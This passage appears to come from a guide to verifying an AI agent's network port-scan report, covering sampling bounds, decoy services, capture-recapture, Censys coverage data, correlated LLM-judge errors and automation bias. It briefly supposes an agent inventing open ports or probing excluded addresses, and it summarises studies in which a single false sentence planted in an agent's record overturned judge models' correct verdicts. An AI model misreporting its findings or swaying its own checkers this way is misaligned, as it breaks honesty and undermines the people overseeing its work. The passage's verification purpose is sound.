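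The best location to scan from is hard to predict. In about 23 percent of networks, the location with the best results in one scan had the worst in another. Scan locations also need to be different enough from each other. Scans through three internet providers in the same Chicago data center together found about 0.4 percent fewer hosts than scans from a typical set of three distant locations, probably because much of their traffic took the same routes.

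Another third of the missing hosts were unreachable in all three scans, often because a network was blocking the scanner. The network at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany answered probes from every location for the first two hours of one scan. After that, it answered only the scanner that spread its probes over 64 source addresses, and its administrators confirmed this. An AI agent that scans a company quickly could trigger the same kind of defense, so that the address blocks it scanned first would look normal and the later ones would look empty.

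A plain port scan would miss fewer SSH hosts than the high SSH figures suggest. Many SSH servers refuse some new connections at random when too many clients have connected without logging in, but they complete the TCP handshake first, so Nmap's default scan would still list the port as open. When Wan and colleagues retried up to eight times, they completed the SSH exchange with 90 percent of the responding addresses at two hosting companies. A checker who retests by trying to complete an SSH exchange could therefore wrongly reject real SSH hosts.

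The format of the probe also affects how many services a scan misses. Durumeric and colleagues report in their history of ZMap that the scanner originally left out the optional TCP settings that ordinary computers include in a SYN. Without them, it found 1.5 to 2.0 percent fewer services on port 80.

Researchers still rely on the location measurements from 2019. *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?* (2025), a study of home networks that use IPv6, cites them to estimate what its scans from four US locations missed, and reports no known similar study for IPv6. Miss rates should be much lower inside a company, where packets travel a short distance. Pittman's three scanners missed nothing on a local network of 20 machines. If an internal scan misses a fifth of the open ports, as in the example, a blocked scanner or an error by the agent is a more likely cause than lost packets.

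### Probing ports that the report leaves out

The most direct way to look for missed ports is to probe a random sample of the address-port pairs that the report does not list as open. The company has 4,094,800 such pairs, of which 300 are actually open. That is about one in 13,600, so a sample of 1,000 has a 7 percent chance of including at least one. The checker would need about 41,000 probes for a 95 percent chance.

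Finding no open ports in a random sample also proves very little unless the sample is huge. The upper-bound formula from the previous section applies here too, but now bounds the number of open ports missing from the report. The table assumes that all 1,200 findings are real and that no random probe finds an open port.

| Random probes, none open | Missed ports still possible | Lowest recall still possible |
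|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 12,200 | 9% |
| 10,000 | about 1,225 | 49% |
| 41,000 | about 300 | 80% |
| 400,000 | about 29 | 98% |
| 900,000 | about 12 | 99% |

If a thousand probes of unlisted host-port pairs find no open ports, the report could still omit ten times as many open ports as it lists. Finding no errors in the same number of listed results would show that nearly all of the findings are real. The results differ because there are far more unlisted pairs than findings. An error rate of 0.3 percent would mean about four false results among the 1,200 findings, but more than 12,000 missed ports among the unlisted pairs.

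At 1,000 probes a second, software can send 41,000 probes in 41 seconds and cover the entire scope in a little over an hour, plus time for retries. Scanning everything again may therefore be more practical than sampling, unless the network is fragile or the scope is far larger.

The checker can also target ports that are likely to be open. Testing ten common ports on every one of the 4,096 addresses takes about 41,000 probes. If 100 of the 300 missed ports are web servers on port 443, this would find almost all of those 100, whereas 41,000 random probes would find about three missed ports in total. However, the result applies only to the ten ports tested. Durumeric and colleagues reported that only 3 percent of HTTP services on the public internet are on port 80, so a check of the usual ports can miss most instances of a service.

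Each apparent miss needs its own reference check, because open ports are so rare among the unlisted pairs that false SYN/ACKs could easily outnumber them. A port may also have opened after the agent's scan, in which case the agent was right to leave it out.

### Looking for services the company already knows about

A company usually knows of at least one service that should be running in each block, such as a file server or a router's login page. The checker can write down one for each of the 16 blocks, confirm that it is running, and look for it in the agent's report. The report may include the services from the first 15 blocks, but it lists nothing in the sixteenth, so the service there will be missing. Checking these 16 services therefore reveals a gap that 1,000 random probes would probably miss.

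The method can also detect misses spread across the network. If the agent had missed a random 20 percent of open ports instead of a whole block, the report would include all 16 known services only about 3 percent of the time. But if it had missed a random 5 percent, the report would include all 16 about 44 percent of the time, so the checker would need more known services to detect the misses reliably.

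Checking the report against known services is efficient because each service is already known to be open, so any that the report omits is a miss. If the checker could draw 59 ports at random from all the open ports on the network and found every one in the report, recall would be at least 95 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Reaching the same conclusion by probing unlisted host-port pairs would take about 190,000 probes.

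Drawing a random sample from all the open ports would require a complete list of them, which would make the check unnecessary. The services people know about tend to be important servers on common ports, which a scan is also most likely to find. Finding 16 out of 16 known services is therefore good evidence that the agent did not skip a whole block, but weak evidence that it found a forgotten test server on port 8081.

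The company can partly solve this by planting services of its own. Before the scan, an administrator opens harmless test services on randomly chosen addresses and ports within the scope, without telling the agent. The company then knows some of the ports the scan should find and exactly when each one opened. Including UDP ports, unusual port numbers and hosts that ignore pings tests whether the scan can find those too.

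The scanning company Censys has tested its own service this way. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Censys*, set up 100 decoy hosts on Google's cloud in September 2024, starting new ones every eight hours so that the results would not depend on when a single scan ran. Censys found the decoys' services after 12.3 hours on average, compared with 76.5 hours for its competitor Shodan, and found all of them within a week. The delay varied greatly by port, which a test using only port 80 would not have shown. Censys took about 2.4 hours to find a web server on port 80 but 75.5 hours to find one on port 500, which Shodan did not find during the experiment.

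The network probably mattered too. Besides scanning the whole internet, Censys scans known cloud networks on 300 ports at least once a day, so it may find a service on Google's cloud more easily than the same service in an office. The company has a similar problem if all its test services sit at unused addresses in one well-connected block, because it would not learn from them whether a firewall on an existing server hides that server from the scanner.

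A planted host can also record the probes it receives. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (2024) used planted hosts in Tokyo, Singapore, Beijing and Shenzhen to study four scanning companies. Some of these hosts had every port closed and still logged 32,035 requests from the companies' scanners.

The company can use such a log to narrow down the cause of a miss. If no probe reached the planted host, the agent never scanned it or something blocked the probe on the way. If a probe arrived and the host replied, the result was lost afterwards. Pittman suspects that ZMap and Masscan failed this way on the closed virtual network because the replies arrived after the scanners had stopped waiting for them.

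### Comparing the report with other records

Most companies have several partial lists of what is on their network, each with different gaps. A checker can compare the report with these lists without sending any probes.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of servers and services | A documented service that the report omits | Services that nobody documented |
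| Lists of listening ports, collected from the hosts | Open ports that the scanner could not reach | Devices that the company can't log in to |
| Address records from routers and from the servers that assign addresses | Devices at addresses where the report lists nothing | Which ports are open on those devices |
| Traffic logs | Services that other machines have used | Idle services, and traffic that does not pass a logging point |

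For the skipped block, any of these would probably be enough. If the address records show 70 active devices there and the report lists none, the checker can tell that something went wrong without knowing which ports are open. The traffic logs might also show that office computers connected to 180 different services in the block during the past week. The checker should count only completed connections, because a log of attempts also includes attempts to reach closed ports.

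Inventories are least reliable for the services that are most important for a scan to find. Companies scan partly because their inventories are incomplete. Durumeric and colleagues describe customers with dozens of cloud providers, thousands of cloud projects and hundreds of thousands of systems exposed to the internet, who struggle to notice new systems or work out who owns them. If an employee started a database last month and told nobody, the inventory and the agent's report may both omit it, and comparing them would not reveal the omission.

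Lists of listening ports are stronger evidence because they come from the machines, not from someone's memory. The company can collect them from every server at once with its management software, but machines that people connected without permission usually don't run it.

A disagreement between the report and a record is a reason to investigate, because the agent may be right. The inventory may list a server that the company switched off years ago. A database may accept connections only from one web server, in which case the agent correctly reported its port as filtered. Even a carefully collected list can have gaps. *Multiple Sides of 36 Coins* (2025) compared port scans for Bitcoin and two related networks with lists from a crawler, a program that finds a network's computers by asking the ones it already knows for more addresses. The crawler's lists served as ground truth, but a misconfiguration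 had blocked IPv6 for one week of the measurements. A comparison in that week would have made correct IPv6 results look like errors.

### Estimating the total from two scans

A second scan can find ports that the agent missed, and the overlap between the two results can be used to estimate how many ports both scans missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes how biologists catch, tag and release some animals, then catch another group later. If most of the later group have tags, the first catch probably included most of the population, whereas few tags suggest that it missed many animals. Researchers have used the same reasoning to estimate the number of undiscovered faults in software, and *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* (2007) adapted it to maps of the internet, with connections between networks in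 place of animals.

Suppose an administrator scans the company's network again and finds 1,300 open ports, of which 1,100 are also in the agent's report. The administrator's scan found 1,100 of the agent's 1,200 ports, or about 92 percent. If it also found 92 percent of all the open ports on the network, then its 1,300 ports are 92 percent of the total. In general, if the scans find *n*₁ and *n*₂ ports and have *m* in common, the estimated total is:

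*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 1,200 × 1,300 / 1,100 ≈ 1,418

There are 1,500 open ports. The two scans together found 1,400 of them and both missed the other 100, but the estimated number missed is only about 18.

The estimate is too low because the method assumes that the scans are independent, meaning that a port missing from one scan is no more likely than other ports to be missing from the second. The results for the separate blocks show that the scans are not independent.

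| | Agent's scan | Administrator's scan | In both | Really open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other 15 blocks | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| Sixteenth block | 0 | 200 | 0 | 300 |
| Whole network | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,100 | 1,500 |

The administrator's scan found 92 percent of the open ports in the 15 blocks but only 67 percent in the sixteenth. A strict firewall may have made the agent's command fail completely on that block and dropped some of the administrator's probes. A port that is hard for one scanner to find is often hard for another, so two scans usually share more misses than the method assumes.

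A confidence interval does not correct this error. The usual formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 1,409 to 1,428 for the company's network, which is narrow but well below the true figure of 1,500, because the formula accounts only for chance and this error comes from the firewall.

Running the agent's command again from the same machine is the worst choice for a second scan. If the command leaves out the sixteenth block, both runs will miss it and find the same 1,200 ports. The formula would then give 1,200 × 1,200 / 1,200 = 1,200, as if nothing were missing. The second scan should start from the company's original list of addresses and ports, not the agent's list of live hosts, and run from a different location, preferably with a different tool.

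The estimate can also be too high. If an agent invents ports, the second scan won't find them, so the formula overstates how many ports the second scan misses. If the 100 ports that appear only in the agent's report were false, removing them would reduce the agent's list to 1,100 entries and the estimate from 1,418 to 1,300. Laptops that change addresses between the scans have a similar effect, since the same open port can appear as two. The checker should verify the entries that appear in only one list before using the formula.

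Calculating the total for each block separately sounds like a solution, but the formula can't handle the sixteenth block, because the scans have no ports in common there and it would have to divide by zero. A variant called the Chapman estimator avoids this by adding one to each count:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1) × (*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

*Onions in the Crosshairs* (2017), a study of how an attacker could count the visitors to a site on the Tor anonymity network, uses this formula for the same reason. For the sixteenth block, the formula gives 1 × 201 / 1 − 1 = 200, the number that the administrator's scan found. The separate estimates add up to 1,400, even further from the truth than 1,418.

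The table is still more useful than either estimate. An agent that reports no open ports in a block where another scan found 200 has almost certainly failed to scan it properly, and the checker can see this without a formula. Capture-recapture is most useful as a warning. If two scans of the same network have few ports in common, at least one is missing a lot, but if they agree closely, they may just be missing the same ports.

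### How Censys measured what it misses

Censys has a harder version of the company's problem, because it tries to list every service on the public internet and has no complete record to compare its list with. To estimate its coverage, Durumeric and colleagues ran a separate ZMap scan of a random 0.1 percent of all combinations of IPv4 address and port over one week in August 2024, then looked up the services it found in Censys's data.

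Hosts that gave nearly identical replies on more than 20 ports first had to be removed from the sample. Only 0.2 percent of hosts did this, but because they reply on every port, their false services outnumber the real ones in a scan of all ports. Censys also leaves such services out of its data, so keeping them in the sample would have made its coverage look much worse than it is.

Censys listed 98 percent of the sampled services on the ten most popular ports, 97 percent of those on the top 100, and 62 percent of those across all 65,000 or so ports. The share is lower across all ports because Censys checks about 200 popular or important ports every day but takes nine months to scan them all. Between full passes, it uses statistical models to guess where other services might be, but many services come and go before it finds them.

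Censys found all the services on the planted hosts within a week, a much better result than for the random sample. Both results can be correct, because the planted services were mostly on common ports in a large cloud network, while the random sample included services on every port and in every kind of network. The random sample is better evidence of overall coverage because nobody chose where its services would be.

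Censys also compared itself with four competitors. It collected every service that any of the five companies listed at 10,000 random addresses and probed each one again to see which were still running. It then calculated the share of these live services that each company had listed.

| What Censys's list is compared with | Top 10 ports | Top 100 ports | All ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services found by the random scan | 98% | 97% | 62% |
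| Live services listed by any of the five companies | 96% | 92% | 82% |

The 82 percent is higher than the 62 percent because a service that none of the five companies found is not in the combined list, so missing it doesn't lower any company's percentage. The same thing happens on the company's network. The agent found 1,200 of the 1,400 ports in the two scans combined, or 86 percent, but only 80 percent of the 1,500 that are really open. The two rows are not perfectly comparable, because the comparison with competitors uses port ranges that don't overlap, so its last figure may exclude the top 100 ports. If it does, the 82 percent overstates Censys's coverage by even more, since Censys does better on popular ports.

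Censys uses the higher number in its marketing. *The Importance of Poppin’ Fresh Data* claims 82 percent coverage across all ports, against 10 percent for Shodan, and does not mention the 62 percent. Another Censys post describes the random scan in some detail but also gives only the 96, 92 and 82 percent figures. A customer who read either page could easily conclude that Censys misses fewer than one in five services, when its own best estimate is closer to two in five.

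The comparison with competitors also shows that capture-recapture can fail badly in practice. Censys listed 96 percent of Shodan's live services and 90 percent of those from two other companies, Fofa and ZoomEye. Capture-recapture would therefore imply that Censys had found at least 90 percent of all services. The figure from the random scan was 62 percent, probably because the companies concentrate on many of the same ports and so miss many of the same services.

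The repeated probes also measured precision, the share of listed services that still respond, which Durumeric and colleagues call accuracy. The number of services each company claims to list was a poor guide to how many are live.

| Company | Services claimed | Share still responding | Estimated live services, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 92% | 730 million |
| Shodan | 810 million | 68% | 550 million |
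| Fofa | 3.1 billion | 20% | 403 million |
| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 10% | 346 million |
| Netlas | 877 million | 49% | 270 million |

Most of the failures were old entries for services that had since gone offline. ZoomEye listed some that it had last scanned more than three years earlier. The team concludes, in an appendix that was not peer reviewed, that a sample of 50 services is enough to estimate the share that responds. A sample that size can distinguish 92 percent from 10 percent, but 46 responses out of 50 would still give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 81 to 98 percent.

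All seven authors work at Censys, which competes with the companies it ranked, and they chose the tests and wrote the software that decided which services were live. If that software handled a protocol differently from a competitor's, it could have rejected real services. The team repeated some checks with Nmap and found no sign of this. Ranking the companies by how recently they had scanned their entries, which does not depend on Censys's software, also gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The 62 percent figure is more credible than the comparisons, since a company has little reason to invent an unflattering figure about itself. It may be too high, because the random scan would have missed some hard-to-reach services that Censys also misses.

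A random 0.1 percent sample works for Censys because the internet has around a billion services, so even a small sample contains many. On the company's network, 0.1 percent of the scope is 4,096 address-port pairs, which would include only one or two of the 1,500 open ports. A network that small is better suited to a complete second scan from another location and a check for known services in every block.

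## When does a clean sample mislead?

If a checker confirms 30 of 30 findings, the upper bound of 9.5 percent on the share of false findings holds only if the checker drew the 30 at random from the whole list, each check counts as separate evidence, and the reference check catches every false finding. The bound also applies only to the list the checker sampled. If one of these conditions fails, the sample can look just as clean while many more of the findings are false.

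### Checking the first or easiest entries

The first entries in a report are often more reliable than the later ones. If the agent reports hosts in the order it scanned them, it found the first ones before its context window filled up and before a firewall had seen enough probes to block the scanner. The agent may also list the results with the best evidence first.

A clean sample can also mislead when the checker picks entries that are easy to verify. A web server that runs all day on port 443 replies clearly to the scanner and later to the checker. A UDP port that rarely answers is harder for both, so the entries a busy checker skips are often the ones the agent was most likely to get wrong.

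Suppose 900 of the company's 1,200 findings are easy to retest and 1 percent of them are false, while 30 percent of the 300 hard ones are false. The list has 99 false findings, or about 8 percent. If the checker retests 30 of the easy findings, all 30 will pass about 74 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for 30 findings chosen at random from the whole list.

No formula can correct for this afterwards, because the sample contains no information about the hard entries. Even if the checker picked the 30 at random from the 900 easy entries, about 86 of those 900 and all 300 hard entries could still be false, which is 32 percent of the list. If the checker took the most convenient entries instead, the sample puts no limit on the number of false entries even in the easy group.

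The checker can fix this by drawing a random sample from the 1,170 entries not yet tested. If 30 of those also pass, the upper bound on the error rate for the whole list is about 9.3 percent. The first 30 checks are still useful because they confirmed 30 entries, and any false finding among them would have been a real error no matter how the checker chose them. A checker can therefore use a convenience sample to show that a report is bad, but not that it is good.

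### Several checks on the same host

Retesting five findings on each of six random hosts may be quicker than retesting 30 findings across the network, but the checker may learn less because errors on one host often have a common cause. A firewall that answers for the host can make all its ports look open, and badly split output can assign a whole group of ports to the wrong address. If four findings on a host are real, the fifth probably is too, so checking it adds little.

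The design effect measures how much evidence the checker loses in this way:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of checks per host, and *r* is the correlation between errors on the same host. Errors on a host are unrelated if *r* is 0, and its findings are either all real or all false if *r* is 1. Suppose 5 percent of all findings are false and *r* is 0.5. If a check shows that one finding on a host is false, each other finding on that host has a 52.5 percent chance of being false.

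The formula comes from the variance of the number of errors on a host. If the *m* checks are uncorrelated, this variance is *m* times that of a single check. Correlation adds *r* times the variance of a single check for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of checks. The total is then 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times the variance for uncorrelated checks.

With five checks per host and *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 30 checks then give only as much information as 10 independent checks, and the bound rises from 9.5 to about 26 percent.

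| Correlation *r* | Design effect | 30 checks on 6 hosts count as | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 21 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 39% |

Dividing by the design effect is an approximation, because the exact bound depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose half of the hosts each have findings that are either all real or all false, and errors on the other half are unrelated to one another. The correlation is again 0.5, but the exact bound is about 17 percent, so 26 percent is cautious.

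Retesting more ports on the same six hosts hardly helps. With *r* = 0.5, a thousand checks on each host would count as only 12 independent checks across all six.

The checker also can't estimate *r* from a clean sample, because the sample contains no errors to compare. Earlier reports with some false findings may provide an estimate. Without such reports, the safe choice is to assume that *r* is 1 and count hosts instead of findings.

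A simpler solution is to draw findings at random instead of hosts. A random sample of 30 of the company's 1,200 findings will fall on about 29 of its 300 hosts, and the ordinary bound is valid however the errors cluster. Suppose every finding on 30 of the 300 hosts is false. A random sample of 30 findings would include none of the false ones about 4 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for a sample of six whole hosts.

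### A reference check that misses false findings

The bound of 9.5 percent assumes that the reference check catches every false finding in the sample. If it catches only a share *s* of them, the checker has to divide the bound by *s*. For a check that catches 70 percent, the bound is 9.5 / 0.7, or about 13.6 percent, which allows about 163 false findings on the company's list instead of 114.

The 70 percent is an average over different kinds of error, and a check can miss one kind entirely. A repeated probe might catch every port that the agent invented but none of the false findings caused by a device on the path injecting replies, as happened in Iran. If most of the false findings are of the second kind, most of them will pass, and checking a larger sample the same way will not help.

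The checker can estimate *s* by testing the method on entries known to be false. If it catches 14 of 20, the best estimate is 70 percent. With so few entries, though, the true rate could be as low as 49 percent, which would put the bound at about 19 percent. Chance could have affected both samples, so the confidence in that 19 percent bound is only 90 percent.

Published error rates for a checking method often measure something else. *Beyond True or False* (2026), a study of vulnerability reports written by language models, used GPT-5 to judge 4,560 cases. Two of the study's researchers reviewed a random 400 of them and found that 9.0 percent of GPT-5's "mismatch" verdicts and 1.5 percent of its "match" verdicts were wrong.

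A check can have a low error rate among its confirmations and still miss a large share of the false findings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 findings are false, and a check confirms all 980 real ones and 6 of the false ones. Only 0.6 percent of its confirmations are wrong, but it has missed 30 percent of the false findings.

A check can also reject real findings, as when an SSH server temporarily refuses new connections. Such errors can make a good list fail, though they can't make a bad one look clean. If a check wrongly rejects 2 percent of real findings, a sample of 30 from a perfect list would have at least one rejection about 45 percent of the time.

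*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a judge to decide whether reported vulnerabilities matched known ones. The judge's errors were mostly wrong rejections. Two security researchers labeled 50 random findings without seeing its decisions and disagreed with it on two, both of which it had wrongly rejected. The team then reviewed every match the judge had accepted in the whole evaluation and found one mistake.

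If the most reliable test is slow, the checker can run a quick one first. A program can retry all 1,200 ports, and an administrator can then check a random 59 of the entries that passed directly on the hosts. If all 59 are real, at most about 5 percent of the entries that passed are false. This bound depends only on the slower test, so it holds even if the quick one catches very few false entries.

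### A second model that repeats the first one's mistake

A second language model that reviews the agent's report is also an imperfect reference check. It may make the same mistakes as the first model, because the two are alike or because it has read the first one's conclusions, so its catch rate can be especially low.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures how alike language models' mistakes are. The models chose the better of two responses in cases where the preferred one was known to the researchers. Five small models with two prompts each made up a panel of ten judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. The design effect formula, with judges in place of checks on one host, shows that the ten judges count as about 3.5 independent ones.

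Better models still tended to make the same errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three models gave only as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of nine judges, which gave about as much independent evidence as two.

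Choosing a model from another company may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. But among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated within one company (0.40) as between companies (0.42). The errors of frontier and small models were much less correlated (0.07), but a mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5 percent of the time by majority vote, slightly less often than the three frontier models from different companies (93.3 percent). Hossain and colleagues tested the models as judges of written answers, so the correlation for port lists is unknown.

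The second problem arises when the checking model sees the first model's report. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, argue that a judge model "may be biased by the candidate report itself." They gave this as a reason for their system's design without measuring it, but three other studies from 2026 measured similar effects.

In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), Brown, Pahwa and colleagues gave four judge models the record of another agent's work and tools to inspect the result. They then added one false sentence claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. That sentence overturned up to 40 percent of the verdicts that the judges had got right without it. In one case, a judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 rows of a database but still marked the work as failed because of the note.

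In 67 to 75 percent of the two Claude models' harmful reversals, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then reversed it. These models also changed their verdicts somewhat more often in longer investigations, though harder cases may partly explain this.

A model that checks ports could be biased by the report it is checking. Suppose the agent reports port 443 as open and a retest gets no reply. A model that has read the report might attribute the missing reply to a lost packet, whereas one that has not would have less reason to treat the port as open.

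False claims can make a model less accurate or more accurate. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to look for vulnerabilities in code and gave them notes from an analysis program. When the notes falsely stated that the code contained a necessary safety check, one DeepSeek model found 64 percent of the vulnerable functions, compared with 75 percent when the notes were true. When the notes falsely warned that repaired functions lacked the check, the model looked for it, found it, and cleared 79 percent of those functions instead of 67 percent.

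If this pattern carries over to port scans, a second model might check "port 443 is open" more carefully than "this block has no open ports," though the second claim is more dangerous to accept. But Brown and colleagues found that false claims of failure usually did more harm than false claims of success, so we can't safely assume that a model will resist either kind.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) also found differences between models. They told eight models that an automated analysis had marked a piece of C or C++ code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE." Six models found more of the vulnerabilities when the label was "VULNERABLE" than when it was "SAFE," by between 4 and 41 percentage points. GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3 found about 9 points fewer. For most models, false alarms rose or fell about as much as correct detections, so the labels mainly changed how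 readily those models reported a vulnerability.

Instructions help only partly. Brown and colleagues told one of their judges not to defer to earlier verdicts, which reduced the harmful reversals from 18 to 5 percent. But the judge also corrected its own mistakes less often when the note was right, with the rate falling from 30 to 12 percent. Liu and Gao had more success with a separate step that compared each note with the code and showed the model which notes were wrong. This recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but a second model gained less, and that gain could have been chance.

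If the second model is given only the address and port number, the report can't influence it, but the two models are still similar and might both read "open|filtered" as "open." If the second model repeats two thirds of the first one's mistakes, it catches only a third of them, and the upper bound on the error rate after 30 clean checks rises to about 29 percent. Adding more models may help little, so it is safer to leave the verdict to ordinary software, as XBOW does.

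### People who accept the AI's answer too readily

People can also rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, a tendency the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls automation bias. Some of the clearest measurements of this bias come from medicine.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

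| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The design resembles a spot check that starts with the most reliable entries, but the comparison does not show how much the ten correct suggestions at the start contributed to the effect. The AI was simulated, so the study measured how people react to advice they think comes from an AI, not how well a real product works.

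Newer trials have used real language models. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of automation bias in physicians who use GPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training each assessed six fictitious cases and could consult the model. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received some suggestions with serious errors inserted. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted the model, and the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. This happened despite their training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

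The largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), had a task closer to checking a list. Its 2,784 participants reviewed suggested values for greenhouse gas emissions, taken from tables in company reports. Those who had to correct each suggestion they rejected accepted more wrong suggestions than the others did. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

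*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI systems that explain their output, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the evidence came from people with little knowledge of the task or little reason to care about the result. Experts doing their usual work showed a much weaker effect or none. An administrator checking the company's own network is more like those experts than like a paid participant reading emissions tables.

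Port checks also require less judgment than mammograms, since a program can record whether a connection succeeded. The risk is greatest when the result is unclear. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. A checker who gets no reply from a port may blame packet loss because the report lists the port as open. If that checker caught only 45.5 percent of false findings, the rate for the most experienced radiologists, the bound would be about 21 percent.

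The checker can reduce this bias by deciding before the test which replies count as "open" and by giving unclear results their own category. Someone else can mix the 30 sampled findings with 10 ports known to be closed or filtered and hide which entries came from the agent. Several of the extra ports should give no reply, because a reset is too easy to recognize. Marking an entry as false should take no more work than confirming it, so the checker should wait until later to investigate the cause.

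Mixing in known entries also measures how many errors the checker catches, but only errors of the kinds included. For example, mixing in ten closed ports would not show whether the checker can recognize a device that imitates a web server.

### Relying on yesterday's sample

A clean sample puts an upper limit on the likely number of false findings in the report it came from. To apply the result to the next report, the company has to assume that the same process produced both, and even a small change to that process can make the assumption false.

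The model may change without anyone at the company knowing. Liu and Gao note that vendors can alter closed models behind the interface customers use. Using a dated version of the model, if the vendor offers one, reduces this risk.

Changes to the prompt can matter as much. Shahriar and colleagues asked eight models to review the same C and C++ code, with an introduction saying either that recognizing safe code prevents delays or that missing a vulnerability could lead to a security breach. With the breach warning, the models found between 14 and 36 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions. The study tested vulnerability detection, not port scanning, but an agent scanning ports also makes judgments, such as how thoroughly to scan and how to interpret an unclear reply.

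A change in the network can introduce new errors. If the company installs a firewall that completes handshakes for the computers behind it, the same agent and scanner may start to report closed ports as open. A larger scan can also introduce errors, because output that fitted into the model's context window for 10 hosts may need to be split for 300.

Improvements do not always carry over either. The best prompt instruction Liu and Gao first found raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points, but it failed on new code. They had picked it as the best of several, and the best result in a group is often partly due to luck.

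Even if nothing changes, many checks can come from only a few runs. Suppose the company has retested 30 random findings in each of 20 daily reports, and all 600 were real. Treating them as 600 separate checks gives an upper bound of 0.5 percent on the rate of false findings. But if an occasional run goes badly wrong, for example because the agent mixes up its output files, each run is effectively one check. After 20 good runs, the company still can't rule out that about 14 percent of future runs will be bad. Those runs are even weaker evidence about rare misconduct, such as probing an excluded address, because a sample of findings is unlikely to reveal it.

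The company can draw a new sample from every report, which takes little effort when a program does the retesting. It can also keep a small test network with known open and closed ports and have the agent scan it after every change of model or prompt. These test scans would reveal many new errors before they reach a real report, but the company would still need a sample from the new report to find errors caused by its own firewalls or the size of its network.

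## What can scan files and logs show that a sample of findings cannot?

A checker retests only 30 of the company's 1,200 findings because each retest takes time and sends traffic to a live network. Comparing the report with the scanner's files sends no traffic, and a short program can check all 1,200 findings against the commands and the raw scan file in seconds, so this check has no sampling error.

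Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), an article about AI-written documentation of old programs, recommends running simple automatic checks on the whole output before an expert checks a sample. These test whether everything in the document exists in the code and whether everything in the code appears in the document. The same two automatic checks work for a port list.

### Comparing the order, the commands, the file and the report

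The company's order lists the addresses and ports to scan. The agent turns the order into commands, the scanner writes a raw scan file, and the agent writes a report from that file. Comparing each of these with the one before it catches different errors by the agent.

| Comparison | Errors it catches |
|---|---|
| Order and commands | Narrower scan than asked, skipped blocks, addresses outside the order |
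| Commands and raw scan file | Failed or unfinished runs, a file from a different scan |
| Raw scan file and report | Invented, misread, misplaced or dropped entries |

The company's 4,096 addresses run from 10.0.0.0 to 10.0.15.255, or 10.0.0.0/20 in the usual notation. If the agent typed 10.0.0.0/21, the command would cover only half of them, and someone skimming the log could easily overlook the changed digit. Nmap's `-sL` option lists every address a command targets without sending them any packets, and Nmap's *Host Discovery* recommends it as a sanity check before a scan. A program can compare that list with the order.

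The program should compare the port numbers, not just count the ports. The option `-p 1-1000` covers 1,000 ports, but they are not the 1,000 common ports that Nmap tests by default. A scan with this option would miss a database on port 3306 and a web server on port 8443.

The second comparison is easiest if Nmap saves its results as XML, a structured text format. Nmap's *XML Output (-oX)* advises programmers to use XML because the ordinary output's layout changes regularly. The XML file contains the exact command, the port numbers, the start and end times, and the reason for each port's label. It also gives the number of addresses that were up, down and scanned in total. If the agent used one command for each of the 16 blocks, the totals should add up to 4,096. A sum of 3,840 means one block is missing.

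The port counts for each host should also add up to the number of ports scanned. The sample file in Nmap's manual covers 1,000 ports but accounts for only 999 (997 closed and two open), probably because someone shortened the example for print. In a real scan, a missing port would be a reason to look at that host again.

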